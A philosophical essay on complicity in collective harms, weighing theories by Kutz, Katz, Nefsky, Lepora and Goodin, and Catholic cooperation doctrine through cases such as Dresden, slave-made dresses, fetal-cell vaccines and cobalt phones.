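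Nefsky doubts that expected harm can give the right verdicts at all. She describes Ms. Lavish, who heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, and Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny flat, has no air conditioning and occasionally drives her old car to go hiking. If one of Lavish's Sunday drives and one of Green's hiking trips produce the same emissions and pleasure, they have the same expected value. So either the harm is too small to outweigh the pleasure, and Lavish does nothing wrong on any Sunday, or it is large enough, and Green does wrong by going hiking. Nefsky finds both results implausible and argues for treating the duty to cut emissions as an imperfect one, with the same leeway as the duty to give to charity.

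Whether the drive seems worthwhile depends partly on which estimate we use. At $1.32, both women would probably think it worth the price. At $20, Lavish might not go. But what a rich driver would pay is a poor measure of how her pleasure weighs against the life of someone in Accra, so it is better to compare her time out with the time others lose. On Broome's lower figure, an afternoon out takes an expected four minutes or so of life from other people, and many would accept that for a trip that mattered to them. On the higher figure it takes nearly an hour, which is a lot to take from strangers for the fun of driving an SUV.

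Someone who drives 100 kilometres for fun every Sunday for fifty years emits 52 tonnes, and by Bressler's estimate has about a 1 in 85 chance of causing a death. The driver has also enjoyed 2,600 Sundays, so the balance of harm and pleasure is the same as for one drive. But 1 in 85 is easier to judge than the 1 in 220,000 chance from one drive, and few people would take a 1 in 85 chance of killing a stranger for a hobby they could easily replace.

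A defender of expected harm can use the same point to answer Nefsky. Green's hike and Lavish's joyride are equally small pro tanto wrongs, but Lavish does this kind of thing hundreds of times more often and deserves much more criticism. This won't satisfy someone who feels that Green does nothing wrong at all. But that feeling may be a response to Green's general restraint, in which case it is little evidence of whether one trip to the woods is wrong.

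The figures also don't measure how much blame a person deserves. Bressler says people shouldn't take their per-person figures too personally, because emissions depend so much on local technology and culture. Hiller argues that for consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, giving money to people in extreme need matters considerably more than giving up Sunday drives.

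## Can someone be complicit without making a difference?

A Sunday driver adds a little to a great harm, and people disagree about whether such a small contribution matters. A customer of a large shop may add nothing at all, if sales never come near the level at which the shop would change its order. Many people would still refuse to buy from a company whose methods appal them, saying they don't want to be part of it. That reason makes sense only if a person can be complicit in a wrong that would have happened in the same way without her.

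### The crews over Dresden

Christopher Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book on complicity, argues that a person can be complicit without making a difference. His main case is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a talk he gave, 8,000 airmen flew in 1,000 aircraft, and just as many people would have died if 999 had gone. Each airman could therefore say that he made no difference and could not have prevented the firestorm. If people were responsible only for harm that depended on them, none of the airmen would be responsible for Dresden.

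The claim about 999 aircraft is doubtful. The post gives a death toll of 35,000, more than most historians estimate, but even 25,000 would average 25 for each aircraft. It is hard to believe that no single crew's bombs killed anyone who would otherwise have lived. Still, we can imagine a raid in which the fire would have destroyed the whole city without any one crew's bombs, and ask whether the crews would then be blameless.

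Kutz thinks they would not, because each man had a participatory intention, meaning that he intended to do his part in something the group was doing together. Anyone who takes part in this way is accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make", a phrase Pauer-Studer quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. Each airman can say "we destroyed Dresden", though not "I destroyed Dresden".

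The intention doesn't have to be enthusiastic. As Katz reads the theory, an airman who opposed the raid and flew only to avoid a dishonourable discharge still took part, because he shared the others' understanding of the aim and acted to carry it out. But taking part does require acting toward the shared aim. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* illustrates this with two people building a sandcastle. One of them is taking part if she fills a bucket to wet the sand, but not if she fills it to pour over the other's head.

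For Kutz, answering for something means owing some response to it, which is not the same as being to blame. In one of his examples, two friends have a picnic, and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other fetches the drinks. Kutz thinks the friend who fetched the drinks owes the gardener something, although she did nothing wrong. For the airmen, the blog post suggests regret, remembrance and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany, but not a charge of homicide.

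Nefsky points out that if the friend with the drinks did nothing she ought not to have done, taking part doesn't by itself make an act wrong. A defender of Kutz can reply that the friend had no reason to expect the damage, whereas the airmen knew what the bombs were for. Nefsky suspects that some people will still ask why shared authorship should make an act wrong if it changes nothing. The reply can explain why we react differently to the picnic and the raid, but it relies heavily on what the airmen knew, and other theories of complicity can use that too.

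Employees often deny having any such intention. Kutz describes an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company puts some of them in land mines, and a pacifist, Miriam, whose university laboratory works on probable weapons technology for the US Defense Department. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that nobody can make sense of her work without supposing that she shares the funder's goal. Pauer-Studer objects that he treats this too much as a fact about Miriam's psychology, when some people are very good at deceiving themselves. She would ask whether Miriam can coherently call her job harmless, given what the institution exists to do. This is a better test for employees, but it doesn't apply to customers, who have no job in the institution.

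### Bob's cart and Big Box

Lepora and Goodin, by contrast, require a causal contribution that is knowing and voluntary, like the getaway driver's. Someone who merely condones a crime or keeps company with the criminal makes no causal contribution, and *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists such people as shady non-contributors. Helpers who acted under duress, however, are complicit but not to blame, according to *What is complicity?*, another summary of their theory.

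A causal condition seems to bring back the problem of the shopper whose choice makes no difference. Katz tests the condition by comparing two sellers. Aisha shops at the cart of Bob, who admits that slaves make his dresses. His business is so small that he would notice one lost sale and consider it when planning the next batch. Carla finds equally beautiful dresses at a national chain called Big Box, and learns from a boycott website that they come from factories that use child slaves. Big Box expects sales to vary and plans for some dresses to be discounted or thrown away. If Carla doesn't buy, its managers will see one more dress on the rack and have no reason to suspect a protest.

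If complicity required making a difference, Aisha could avoid it by buying a slave-made dress from Big Box instead of shopping at Bob's cart. Katz, who takes this point from the philosopher Julia Driver, finds it worrying, and it is hard to disagree. A slave-owner's customers would stop being complicit once the business grew so large that no single purchase made a difference.

Katz responds by distinguishing making a difference from causal contribution. You causally contribute to an outcome if you are one of its causes, even if it would have happened without you. Imagine that ten thousand strangers, acting independently, each throw a rock at Chen. The rocks all hit him at the same moment, and ten would have been enough to kill him. Chen would have died even if any one thrower had held back. If that showed that a thrower was not a cause, nobody would have caused his death.

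Lawyers and philosophers have a test for such cases, which counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Katz explains it with a vote. A motion needs three votes, and A, B, C and D all vote for it. A's vote wasn't sufficient on its own, and it wasn't necessary, since the other three would have carried the motion. But the votes of A, B and C were sufficient together, and those of B and C alone would not have been. So A's vote was a cause, and by the same reasoning so were the others.

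Katz words the test loosely, calling A's vote a necessary part of the set of all four votes, which it isn't. Suppose E kicks a rock during the vote. The votes of A, B and C and the kick are together sufficient to carry the motion, so under this wording the kick might also seem to be a cause. Katz therefore has to add that we should consider only the kinds of act that normally affect votes. The stricter wording doesn't need this rule, because A, B and C carry the motion with or without the kick.

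Now suppose that Big Box would drop the dresses if fewer than 10,000 people a year bought them, and that a million people besides Carla do. Her purchase and any 9,999 of the others were together enough to keep the dresses on sale, but those 9,999 alone were not. Carla is therefore one of the causes of what Big Box does. She also acted freely and had read the website, so Katz concludes that she meets Lepora and Goodin's conditions and is complicit.

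Lepora and Goodin reach the same conclusion by asking whether an act could have been essential to the wrong in some situation close to the real one. Carla's purchase could have been essential if 9,999 other people had bought a dress and everyone else had independently decided not to. This is less convincing than the vote, because a world in which Big Box loses 99 percent of its customers for the dress isn't obviously close to the real one. The set test avoids this problem because it uses only purchases that people actually made. It does assume that Big Box's decision depends on sales at some level. If a government paid Big Box to stock the dresses regardless of sales, Carla's money might cause nothing, in which case she would not be complicit on this theory.

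Budolfson raises a different objection. He argues that if one purchase can't affect a distant producer's output, it can't affect the producer's revenue either, so buying the product doesn't support the producer. That may be true of a farm at the far end of a long supply chain, but in Katz's example the shop is itself a wrongdoer, and Carla paid it directly.

Katz compares Carla, who buys a slave-made dress from Big Box, with someone who takes a discarded one out of the skip behind the store. The person who takes the discarded dress almost certainly contributes nothing to what Big Box does. If Carla's payment also contributed nothing, she could say that she too was only using up waste.

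Some philosophers think people can be complicit without contributing to the harm. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, extends Kutz's principle so that people are to blame for a collective harm if they knowingly take part, even if their efforts have no effect. Katz discusses a Nazi whom all the other Nazis despise and who posts propaganda that nobody reads. Katz calls this attempted complicity, which may be just as ugly as complicity but is wrong for another reason. Such cases are rare among users of a technology, who seldom intend to further the wrong.

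### Do customers join in?

Kutz's theory fits the airmen better than it fits Carla. She buys a dress because she wants one, not to help Big Box make a profit or to do her part in anything. Kutz accepts that a lot of harm is like this. He calls harm unstructured when many people cause it without any joint project. Nefsky's examples of unstructured harm are driving and buying goods that aren't fair trade.

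David Schwartz tries to include customers among the complicit by treating them and the company as one group. He argues that making, marketing and selling clothes is a single activity that succeeds only if somebody buys them, so buying is an essential part of it. He adds that many people identify strongly with being consumers. Katz replies that Carla could identify strongly with that role without sharing the aim that unites Big Box's staff, which is to sell things at a profit.

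Adrienne Martin groups Carla with the other customers instead. Writing about factory-farmed meat, she grants that no single buyer makes a difference to the farms. But the buyers' purchases together signal demand, so the group aids the farms' wrongdoing, and anyone who buys joins the group and shares in its complicity. Katz objects that the buyers are not doing anything together, since few shoppers think about other shoppers, let alone aim to signal demand. Martin is right that the customers collectively keep the business going, but she doesn't explain why this makes each of them a member of a group, as the airmen on a raid were. It would be simpler to say that each purchase is one of the causes.

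Driver also begins with Kutz's idea of participation, but she holds that an act counts as taking part only if it is the sort of act that can contribute causally to such outcomes. Buying meat is that sort of act, even when a particular purchase has no effect.

In *Why I am a Vegan*, Tristram McPherson does without the idea of a group. He argues that it is typically wrong to try to benefit by cooperating with the wrongful parts of someone else's plan. In his example, Alice has small children and wants a house on a quiet street near a school. The estate agent with the best selection is a racist who shows such houses only to people of Alice's race. If she turns him down, another buyer of the same race will take her place, so her choice affects neither the neighbourhood nor his profits. McPherson thinks that using him would still be wrong if other agents had reasonable houses to offer.

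Of these proposals, this one applies most persuasively to ordinary customers, because Alice doesn't have to share the agent's aims, only see what he is doing and take her share of the benefit. Katz agrees that customers play a role in such plans, but asks what makes it a role if nothing they did could ever affect the plan. In Katz's view, the answer has to be causal. McPherson could reply that the agent's scheme consists of selling houses to people like Alice, so her purchase is an instance of the wrong and not a distant cause of it. That reply works in the estate agent's case but less well in Carla's, because the slavery she objects to took place before she came into the shop.

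### Ten thousand pints of water

Nefsky thinks that theories of participation can't tell people why they should bother, which is what most people want to know from them. She uses a 1984 case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand men in a desert are suffering from intensely painful thirst. Ten thousand other people each have a pint of water and can pour it into a cart, which will carry the water to the men to be shared equally. If most people pour, the men's pain will stop. But one pint gives each man only a ten-thousandth of a pint more, about a drop, which seems too little to change how anybody feels.

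Suppose a woman with a pint of water asks why she should give it to the thirsty men. A follower of Kutz tells her that she would be doing her part in relieving their thirst. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) replies that this assumes what the woman doubts, because if her pint does nothing for the men, it is hard to see why pouring it would be part of relieving them. Nefsky's earlier paper describes a group pushing a car uphill. One of them, Small, is an adult with the muscles of a two-year-old, and his pushing neither speeds up the car nor makes the work easier for the others. It would be strange to tell him that pushing is his fair share of the work.

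The follower of Kutz might say that pouring is her part because it expresses solidarity with the men, but she could express solidarity equally well by holding up a banner, and then drink the water. An answer to her question has to give her a reason to do the particular kind of act that would relieve the men if enough people did it, and solidarity doesn't. So the theory either assumes that the pint helps or gives her no special reason to pour it.

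The same difficulty affects Carla. If the problem with buying the dress is the attitude it expresses, she could buy it and still show regard for the slaves by campaigning against slavery. Katz considers this case, making Carla a member of Students against Sweatshops, and can say only that she would show slightly more regard for the slaves by not buying the dress.

In 2020, Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren tried to avoid the dilemma with an account of participation that doesn't depend on intentions or attitudes. On their account, you take part in causing an outcome if you and enough other people add to the quantity that produces it, such as water in the cart or carbon dioxide in the air. This would make every driver a participant in climate change, which looks like an advantage.

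Nefsky objects to Wieland and van Oeveren's account with a case about a vending machine. Two starving hikers have no money, and granola bars cost four dollars each. One passer-by has a five-dollar note, another has a ten-dollar note, and a third has only a quarter. The machine gives no change. The notes buy three bars, and adding the quarter isn't enough to buy a fourth. On Wieland and van Oeveren's account, the third person still has a moral reason to put the quarter in, because it adds to the money in the machine. Nefsky finds this implausible. She adds that, on their account, someone at the water cart could take part by pouring in one drop and keeping the rest of her pint, but the men would go on suffering if everyone did that.

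These are good objections to Wieland and van Oeveren, but they don't damage Katz's position in the same way, because something can add to a quantity without being a cause of what the quantity does. The quarter fails the test for being a cause because the two notes were enough for three bars, and no set of payments needed the quarter to reach the price of another bar.

Nefsky also limits her dilemma to outcomes that are still open, such as how severe climate change will be. She treats settled outcomes as a separate problem, and in those cases she sometimes shares the feeling that a person should not take part. In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand torturers each turn up a dial by an amount too small for the victim to feel. She thinks that even the last torturer has some reason not to turn it, though by then the full pain is inevitable. The case of George the chemist, whose weapons job someone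 else will take if he refuses it, also belongs with the settled outcomes.

The same is true of Dresden, at least as Kutz tells it. His theory is mainly about what people owe after a group has acted, and most of that survives Nefsky's dilemma. But the dilemma does undermine using his theory to persuade someone to leave the car at home.

### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky's own answer to the woman with the pint is that her pint could help. In a 2016 post for *Featured Philosop-her*, written before either party had chosen its candidate for that year's American election, Nefsky supposes that Trump will run against Clinton. Nefsky conjectures that people who vote for Clinton don't expect her to win by one vote, but do think of their vote as a small, real step towards getting her elected. Nefsky thinks that they are right, and that it is a mistake to assume that an act is useless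 unless the result would have been different without it.

Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, gives two conditions under which an act can help in this sense. It must be possible, at the time, that the outcome will fail to happen partly because too few people act in this way, and also possible that it will happen partly because enough people do. Asker's example is passengers bailing out a ship that is taking on water. If the ship has infallible pumps that will start just in time, a passenger's bucketful may be one of the causes of its staying afloat, but it doesn't help, because the ship was never going to sink. Without the pumps, each bucketful can help, even if the ship would have stayed afloat with one fewer.

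Because of this distinction, Katz's test and Nefsky's can give different results for the shopper. Carla is one of the causes of Big Box's sales however many customers it has. But on Nefsky's conditions, her staying away can help to end the trade only if it is possible that the trade will end partly because enough people stay away. That is possible if a boycott is spreading. If a million people will go on buying the dress whatever happens, her staying away cannot help, and she is like the passenger on the ship with pumps.

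Asker argues that Nefsky's theory of helping has the same faults that Nefsky criticised in other theories. Nefsky criticised expected-harm theories for sometimes giving no reason to act, or one so weak that a small convenience outweighs it, and other theories for giving reasons that are disconnected from the outcome. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, argues that Nefsky's theory gives bad results in some cases, and that if we do have a reason to act where we can't make a difference, it can't be the one she gives.

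The worry about weight seems right to me. The conditions require only that an outcome be possible, so a one-in-a-billion chance meets them as well as an even chance does. They can show that pouring the pint isn't pointless, but not that it is worth going thirsty for. To know whether it is worth it, the woman would need to know how likely the plan is to succeed and how much her pint adds, which brings back most of the arithmetic the theory was meant to avoid.

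### Which users are complicit?

Suppose that Big Box also sells towels made by well-paid workers, and that Carla knows about the slaves. The theories have different implications for three things she might do.

| Theory | Buys the slave-made dress | Buys a towel | Takes a dress from the skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutz: she intends to do her part in the group's project | Not complicit | Not complicit | Not complicit |
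| McPherson: she tries to benefit by cooperating with the wrongful part of a plan | Complicit | Not complicit | Probably not complicit |
| Lepora and Goodin, as Katz applies them: she knowingly and voluntarily becomes one of the causes | Complicit | Complicit, if the money helps to sustain the wrong | Almost certainly not complicit |

The most practical disagreement is about buying harmless things from a company that also sells harmful ones, as many companies do. McPherson imagines a grocer who sells decent food and also supplements that she makes from the bone marrow of slaves in her basement. He thinks that a customer without other good sources of food may buy the vegetables, because only the supplements belong to the wrongful part of the plan. Katz is stricter and thinks that an agency that gives arts funding to a government engaged in ethnic cleansing is complicit even if it earmarks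 every penny for the arts, partly because the gift lends the government legitimacy.

The facts about the money should settle most such cases. If the profit on towels pays for the slave-made dresses, buying a towel contributes to them. If towels compete with the dresses for shelf space, buying one may help displace them. A customer usually can't find out which is true, and on Lepora and Goodin's conditions she isn't complicit if she had no good reason to believe she was contributing.

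Kutz's theory applies to only a few users of technology. People who agree to flood a website with traffic until it crashes are like the airmen, since each adds a little and all of them share the aim. People who phone their mothers share no such aim, so the causal theory is more useful for them. On that theory, a user is complicit when four things are true: somebody else is doing wrong, the user knows or should know about it, she has a real choice, and her payment or use is among the things that keep the wrong going. A worker who must carry the phone her employer chose may meet the other conditions, but she lacks a real choice, which gives her at least an excuse.

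Complicity requires that somebody else is doing wrong, so a driver's own exhaust doesn't make him complicit. But the test of sets does answer one of Sinnott-Armstrong's arguments, that his drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming. A's vote was neither necessary nor sufficient for the motion to pass, yet the test counts it as a cause. Similarly, if some quantity of carbon dioxide is enough to cause a flood, and the drive is a necessary part of one set of emissions that reaches that quantity, the drive is a cause of the flood, even though other drivers would have caused it without him. Sinnott-Armstrong can still say that his drive is a very small cause.

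## What makes involvement more or less serious?

Alice knowingly drove a bank robber to his safe house, and Carla bought a slave-made dress from a huge chain. On the causal theory of complicity, both are complicit, but few people would blame them equally. A user who learns that she is complicit therefore still needs to know how serious her complicity is.

### Lepora and Goodin's factors

Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, a summary of their book, grade a contribution to someone else's wrong by how close it is to the wrong, how easily it can be undone and how often it happens, among other things. The book also has a formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves, before anyone weighs her reasons for acting. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives it as:

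blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how bad the principal wrong is. Responsibility depends on the same knowledge and free choice that made Alice complicit. Shared purpose is how far the accomplice wants what the wrongdoer wants.

Responsibility multiplies every other factor, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, and has no responsibility for the robbery, deserves no blame even though it could not go ahead without him. Contribution depends partly on whether the act was essential to the wrong. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin does something essential to the murder, while the role of a back-up assassin who never has to fire only might have been essential. Katz reports that, for Lepora and Goodin, a contribution also shrinks as more people contribute, and as more choices and accidents come between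 the act and the wrong. Carla's contribution is tiny on both counts.

Badness is how wrong an act is, regardless of how much the wrongdoer is to blame for it. georgia15's notes, *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, include one of the book's examples, in which Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim did the worse thing, but he acted under duress, so Sam deserves more of the blame.

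The formula is less exact than it looks. Its second half leaves out badness, so wanting an exam cheat to succeed could add as much blame as wanting slavery to continue, unless the score for shared purpose already accounts for the difference. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a 2013 review of the book, calls the framework "a bit clunky" but useful for thinking through a hard case. The reviewer also stresses that complicity may be the best option available. Oskar Schindler was able to protect Jews from the Holocaust by contributing to the Nazi war effort.

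### A tiny share of a great wrong

Suppose we give slavery a badness score of a million and cheating in a physics exam a score of ten. Carla supplies a millionth of what keeps the slave-made dresses on sale, and a student who gives a classmate the answers supplies half of what makes the cheating work. If both are fully responsible and neither shares the wrongdoer's purpose, Carla scores 1 and the student scores 5. But Katz thinks it is worse to contribute a little to slavery than to help someone cheat in physics, and most people would surely agree. We could score slavery at ten million instead, but then we would be choosing the numbers to fit the answer we already had.

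Katz accepts that a smaller contribution makes an act less wrong, so he looks for reasons to avoid complicity that don't depend on how much a person contributes. Some of these reasons concern Carla herself. If she believes that slavery is an outrage, paying for it undermines her integrity, and a habit of small complicities may make her careless about large ones.

The other reason concerns the slaves. In Katz's example, Bahani works at the only knife shop in town and sells a knife to Ryder, who is talking as if he means to go on a stabbing spree. Even if Ryder never hurts anyone, Bahani has shown too little regard for the people he might have stabbed. Carla shows a similar disregard for the slaves if she knows about them and could easily buy another dress. This is the better reason, because refusing for the sake of one's own integrity focuses on the shopper rather than the slaves. It also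 doesn't weaken as the number of customers grows. But Katz thinks such disregard is closer to giving offence than to a clear moral wrong.

He tests how much all this weighs by changing the price of a similar dress from FairClothing, which in this version really does treat its workers well:

- At the same price, Carla has no good reason to choose the slave-made dress, and buying it is wrong.
- At three times the price, if Carla is poor and needs the dress for her daughter's first day at school, buying the slave-made one may not be wrong on balance.
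- At three times the price, if Carla can reasonably afford it, Katz leans towards saying that she should pay, but he isn't sure.

Katz thinks that even if Carla is well off, buying the cheap dress may not be wrong on balance if she gives what she saves to an effective charity, though it would be better to avoid the dress and still give. So on his view, a tiny complicity is a real reason against buying, but usually a weak one. It is decisive when the alternative costs about the same, but a serious need can easily outweigh it.

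### How essential the harm is to the product

In *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, Budolfson doubts that complicity as such can tell us what to buy. Oil companies routinely commit abuses, and their fuel transports almost everything sold in shops, so a simple rule against complicity would forbid nearly every purchase. He proposes that we ask how essential the harm is to what we are buying, measured by how much the world would have to change for the same act to succeed without that harm.

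In one of his cases, criminals who commit atrocities control the supply of avocados. Growing avocados doesn't require the atrocities, so buying one need not be seriously wrong. Buying an avocado would be much worse if it were a variety that grows only when watered with human blood.

Another case compares two skin creams that cause the same total harm. One contains a substance that its makers can get only by painfully killing innocent people, and each victim yields enough for about 100,000 bottles. The other is made in the normal way but needs more supplies and fuel, and its harm comes from the companies that provide them. Budolfson expects most people to say that a customer must choose the second cream, even if her choice makes no difference to anyone. The amount of harm and the size of her contribution don't easily explain this, so whether the harm is essential to the product seems to be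 a further factor to add to Lepora and Goodin's list.

Whether a harm is essential to a product depends on how we describe the product. Slavery isn't essential to dresses, because FairClothing sells them without it. But if Big Box can sell at its prices only because slaves do the sewing, slavery is essential to Big Box's dresses. Budolfson treats the essential parts of a business plan as tied to the goods it produces. This is sensible, but it requires shoppers to know the business plan.

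The test is easier to apply to pollution. An oil company could stop its abuses and still sell the same petrol, but no regulation can make petrol burn without producing carbon dioxide. By this test, a driver should worry more about her car's emissions than about the company's conduct.

### The Catholic doctrine of cooperation

Catholic moral theologians had a detailed scale for the seriousness of involvement in wrongdoing long before Lepora and Goodin wrote theirs. They call such involvement cooperation in evil and sort cases by four distinctions, which a bank robbery can illustrate.

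| Distinction | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or material | The lookout wants the robbery to succeed | The teller helps without wanting it to |
| Immediate or mediate | The teller takes part in the act itself by handing over the money | A floor plan makes the act possible |
| Proximate or remote | Someone draws a plan of this bank for the robber | A shop sold the paper for the plan |
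| Active or passive | Someone draws the plan | A guard who ought to raise the alarm looks away |

The doctrine holds that formal cooperation, which means sharing the wrongdoer's aim, is always wrong, however large the benefit. Immediate material cooperation is always wrong when the act is a grave attack on human life. Other material cooperation can be permissible if there is a proportionate reason, meaning a good serious enough to justify that degree of involvement. The doctrine therefore sets fixed limits, whereas Lepora and Goodin use a sliding scale.

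### Vaccines and two cell lines

In June 2003 Debra Vinnedge, who ran a Florida group called Children of God for Life, wrote to Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, then head of the Vatican's doctrinal office. She asked whether Catholic parents could refuse school-required vaccines made with cells from aborted fetuses. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican advisory body, answered her two years later. Its reply was published in English as *Moral Reflections on Vaccines Prepared from Cells Derived from Aborted Human Fetuses* (2006).

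The cells belonged to two lines, WI-38 and MRC-5, which scientists had grown from the lung tissue of two aborted fetuses in the 1960s. Manufacturers used them to make vaccines against rubella, hepatitis A and chickenpox, among other diseases. Neither abortion was done to make a vaccine. According to the Academy, one was done because the family felt it had too many children, and the other for "psychiatric reasons".

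The Academy judged people by their role. It considered making and selling such vaccines wrong in principle, because this could encourage more abortions. It held that health authorities that accepted the vaccines were more deeply involved than the families who used them. In its view, parents and doctors cooperated only very remotely in the original abortions, but more closely in the marketing of the vaccines.

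The Academy was most concerned about parents' passive cooperation, or failure to object. It told them to use other vaccines where these existed. Where none existed, parents should press governments and health systems to provide them, campaigning in writing, through associations and in the mass media. They should also abstain from the vaccine if they could do so without significant risk to children or the public. Otherwise they could use it for the time being.

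The case for vaccination was clearest with rubella. The disease is usually mild in children, but a woman who catches it early in pregnancy will very probably infect the fetus. The American epidemic of 1964 caused 20,000 cases of congenital rubella, with 11,250 miscarriages and surgical abortions. The Academy warned that parents who refused the vaccine would share responsibility for the malformations rubella caused and for the abortions that followed. This argument is powerful because the refusers themselves want to prevent abortions.

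On Lepora and Goodin's account, a parent who had her child vaccinated against rubella in 2005 could not be complicit in an abortion in the 1960s, because nothing she did could contribute to it. Manufacturers kept using the same two cell lines, so another dose didn't require another abortion, whereas Bob needs more slave labour for his next batch of dresses. Budolfson's test leads to a similar conclusion, because Japanese companies made rubella vaccine with rabbit cells, so abortion was not essential to vaccinating people against rubella. Under the doctrine of passive cooperation, it matters whether a person who benefits from a past wrong has spoken against it, which is not a factor in either theory.

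The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican's doctrinal office, applied the same principles to Covid-19 vaccines in its *Note on the morality of using some anti-Covid-19 vaccines* (2020). Catholics could accept a vaccine connected with these abortions if no morally irreproachable one was available to them, because their cooperation in the abortions was remote and the danger from the disease was grave. The note took accepting such a vaccine to imply opposition to abortion rather than approval of it. It encouraged companies and health agencies to supply other vaccines, but didn't repeat the 2005 instructions to families about campaigning. Vaccination was to remain voluntary, though anyone who refused for reasons of conscience had to do their utmost, by other means, to avoid infecting people, especially those who could not be vaccinated themselves.

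The connection to fetal cell lines also differed between vaccines. Pfizer and Moderna had used one only in a laboratory test, a link that the US Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Memo to bishops on vaccines for COVID-19* describes as "relatively remote". Johnson & Johnson used one in manufacturing.

### The Catholics who refused

Some Catholics rejected the permission. Crisis Magazine's *On the moral illicitness of the use of vaccines* argues that it is wrong to use vaccines made from such cells. What's Wrong with the World's *Covid vaccines* (2021) reports that Bishops Athanasius Schneider and Strickland accepted the principle of cooperation but denied that it allowed these vaccines. Schneider saw a contradiction between rejecting abortion in all cases and accepting the vaccines in cases of "urgent need".

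This objection is hard to reconcile with the principle, because the absolute ban covers abortion and sharing in its aim, while the doctrine is meant for judging people who are less directly involved. *Never-Ending Story of the Use of Vaccines Derived from Aborted Infants* (Balák, 2017) makes the more basic complaint that consequentialism and proportionalism, which judge acts by weighing their good and bad results, dominate the moral assessment of the vaccines. But a proportionate reason counts only after the doctrine has ruled out formal cooperation, so the assessment doesn't depend on results alone.

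A better argument for refusing comes from the Academy itself, which says that using the vaccines helps build social acceptance of how drug companies work. If everyone uses the product and complains, a company may reasonably ignore the complaints. Refusing is a signal that demands more of the objector. But it can also harm strangers, who may catch the disease.

In *Prudential Use of the Morally Controversial COVID-19 Vaccines*, Austriaco (2021), a molecular biologist and Catholic theologian who helped manage the pandemic in the Philippines, shows how much that cost matters. He imagines three 26-year-old women considering whether to refuse the Johnson & Johnson vaccine as a witness against abortion. He concludes that a data analyst who lives alone and works from home may refuse. A physical therapist in a nursing home may refuse only if she also resigns, because some of her patients could not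 receive the vaccine. If she can't afford to resign, she has a duty to accept it. A well-known anti-abortion campaigner who works from home may even have a duty to refuse, because her acceptance could mislead people who look to her.

The dispute has continued over school vaccination. In 2026 CIDRAP's *Catholic bishops tell Florida AG there's no theological reason* reported that Florida's bishops saw no theological basis for exemptions from it. But Catholic Culture's *US dioceses vary in granting, denying religious exemptions to vaccines* describes different policies elsewhere. The Christian Post's *Religious freedom challenge to school vaccination mandate emerges* (2026) reports that a challenge to Maine's rules, which cites the cell lines, is before the US Supreme Court.

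### Ignorance and lack of alternatives

Most users of a harmful technology know less than the parents who wrote to the Vatican. Whether their ignorance excuses them depends on how much effort we could have expected them to make to find out, which presumably depends on the stakes. Katz thinks that looking up a boycott website isn't much to ask when the issue is child slavery.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman is more lenient. According to a review excerpted by Philosophy News, he holds that all blame traces back to a wrong the person committed knowingly. A shopper who never wondered who made her phone would be to blame only if she had earlier avoided finding out, knowing that she shouldn't. The reviewer notes that this would make many everyday judgements of blame mistaken. The view also seems to favour incurious people, since someone who worries about supply chains and buys anyway is easier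 to blame than someone who has never thought about them.

People may also know about a wrong without knowing that they contribute to it. Jensen (2017), in *Are Individual Citizens Morally Responsible for Policy Outcomes?*, argues that voters usually have this excuse for the direct effects of their votes, because they believe one vote is insignificant. Many shoppers believe the same about one purchase. The excuse is good for people who have never had reason to doubt that belief, but weaker for anyone who has seen the calculations about chickens.

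Lack of alternatives can also justify using a technology, as it does for the nurse driving to her night shift. In March 2021, Austriaco writes, the Philippines had secured 110 million COVID-19 vaccine doses for 110 million people, while the United States had secured about ten per citizen. Filipinos had to take whichever vaccine was available when they reached the front of the queue. An American who could get a different brand the following week had much less reason to accept one she objected to.

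People who have no alternative to a technology are excused for using it, but not necessarily for staying silent about it. The Academy thought that parents without another vaccine were acting under "moral coercion", but it still expected them to demand an alternative. The same standard seems fair for other technologies, provided that speaking up doesn't put someone's job or safety at risk.

### Four owners of one phone

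Suppose that a phone company buys cobalt from a mine that uses forced labour. Paid miners could dig the same cobalt, so forced labour isn't essential to making phones, though this company may need it to keep its prices as they are. The severity of the wrong and its connection with the product are the same for every owner of the company's phones, but the owners differ in the other factors.

| Owner | Contribution | Knowledge | Freedom | Shares the aim? | Seriousness |
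|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warehouse worker whose employer makes her carry the phone | Tiny, since the employer bought it | Has read about the mine | Would lose her job if she refused | No | Little or no blame |
| A buyer who checked and found a convincing but false "fair mining" label | Tiny | None, after reasonable effort | Free | No | No blame |
| A buyer who replaces a working phone every year | Small, but repeated | Has read about the mine | Free, with a similar phone on sale at the same price | No | Some blame, more with each phone |
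| A buyer who also lobbies against mine inspections to keep phones cheap | Small as a customer, perhaps large as a lobbyist | Knows about the forced labour | Free | Yes, he wants the forced labour to continue | Grave, and formal cooperation in Catholic terms |

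## Is it enough to use less, choose better or compensate?

The man who replaces a working phone every year, knowing about the mine, has options besides carrying on or giving up phones. He could keep each phone for four years, buy from a company with a cleaner supply chain, send money to the miners, or go on buying while pressing the company to change its supplier. These are all forms of harm minimisation.

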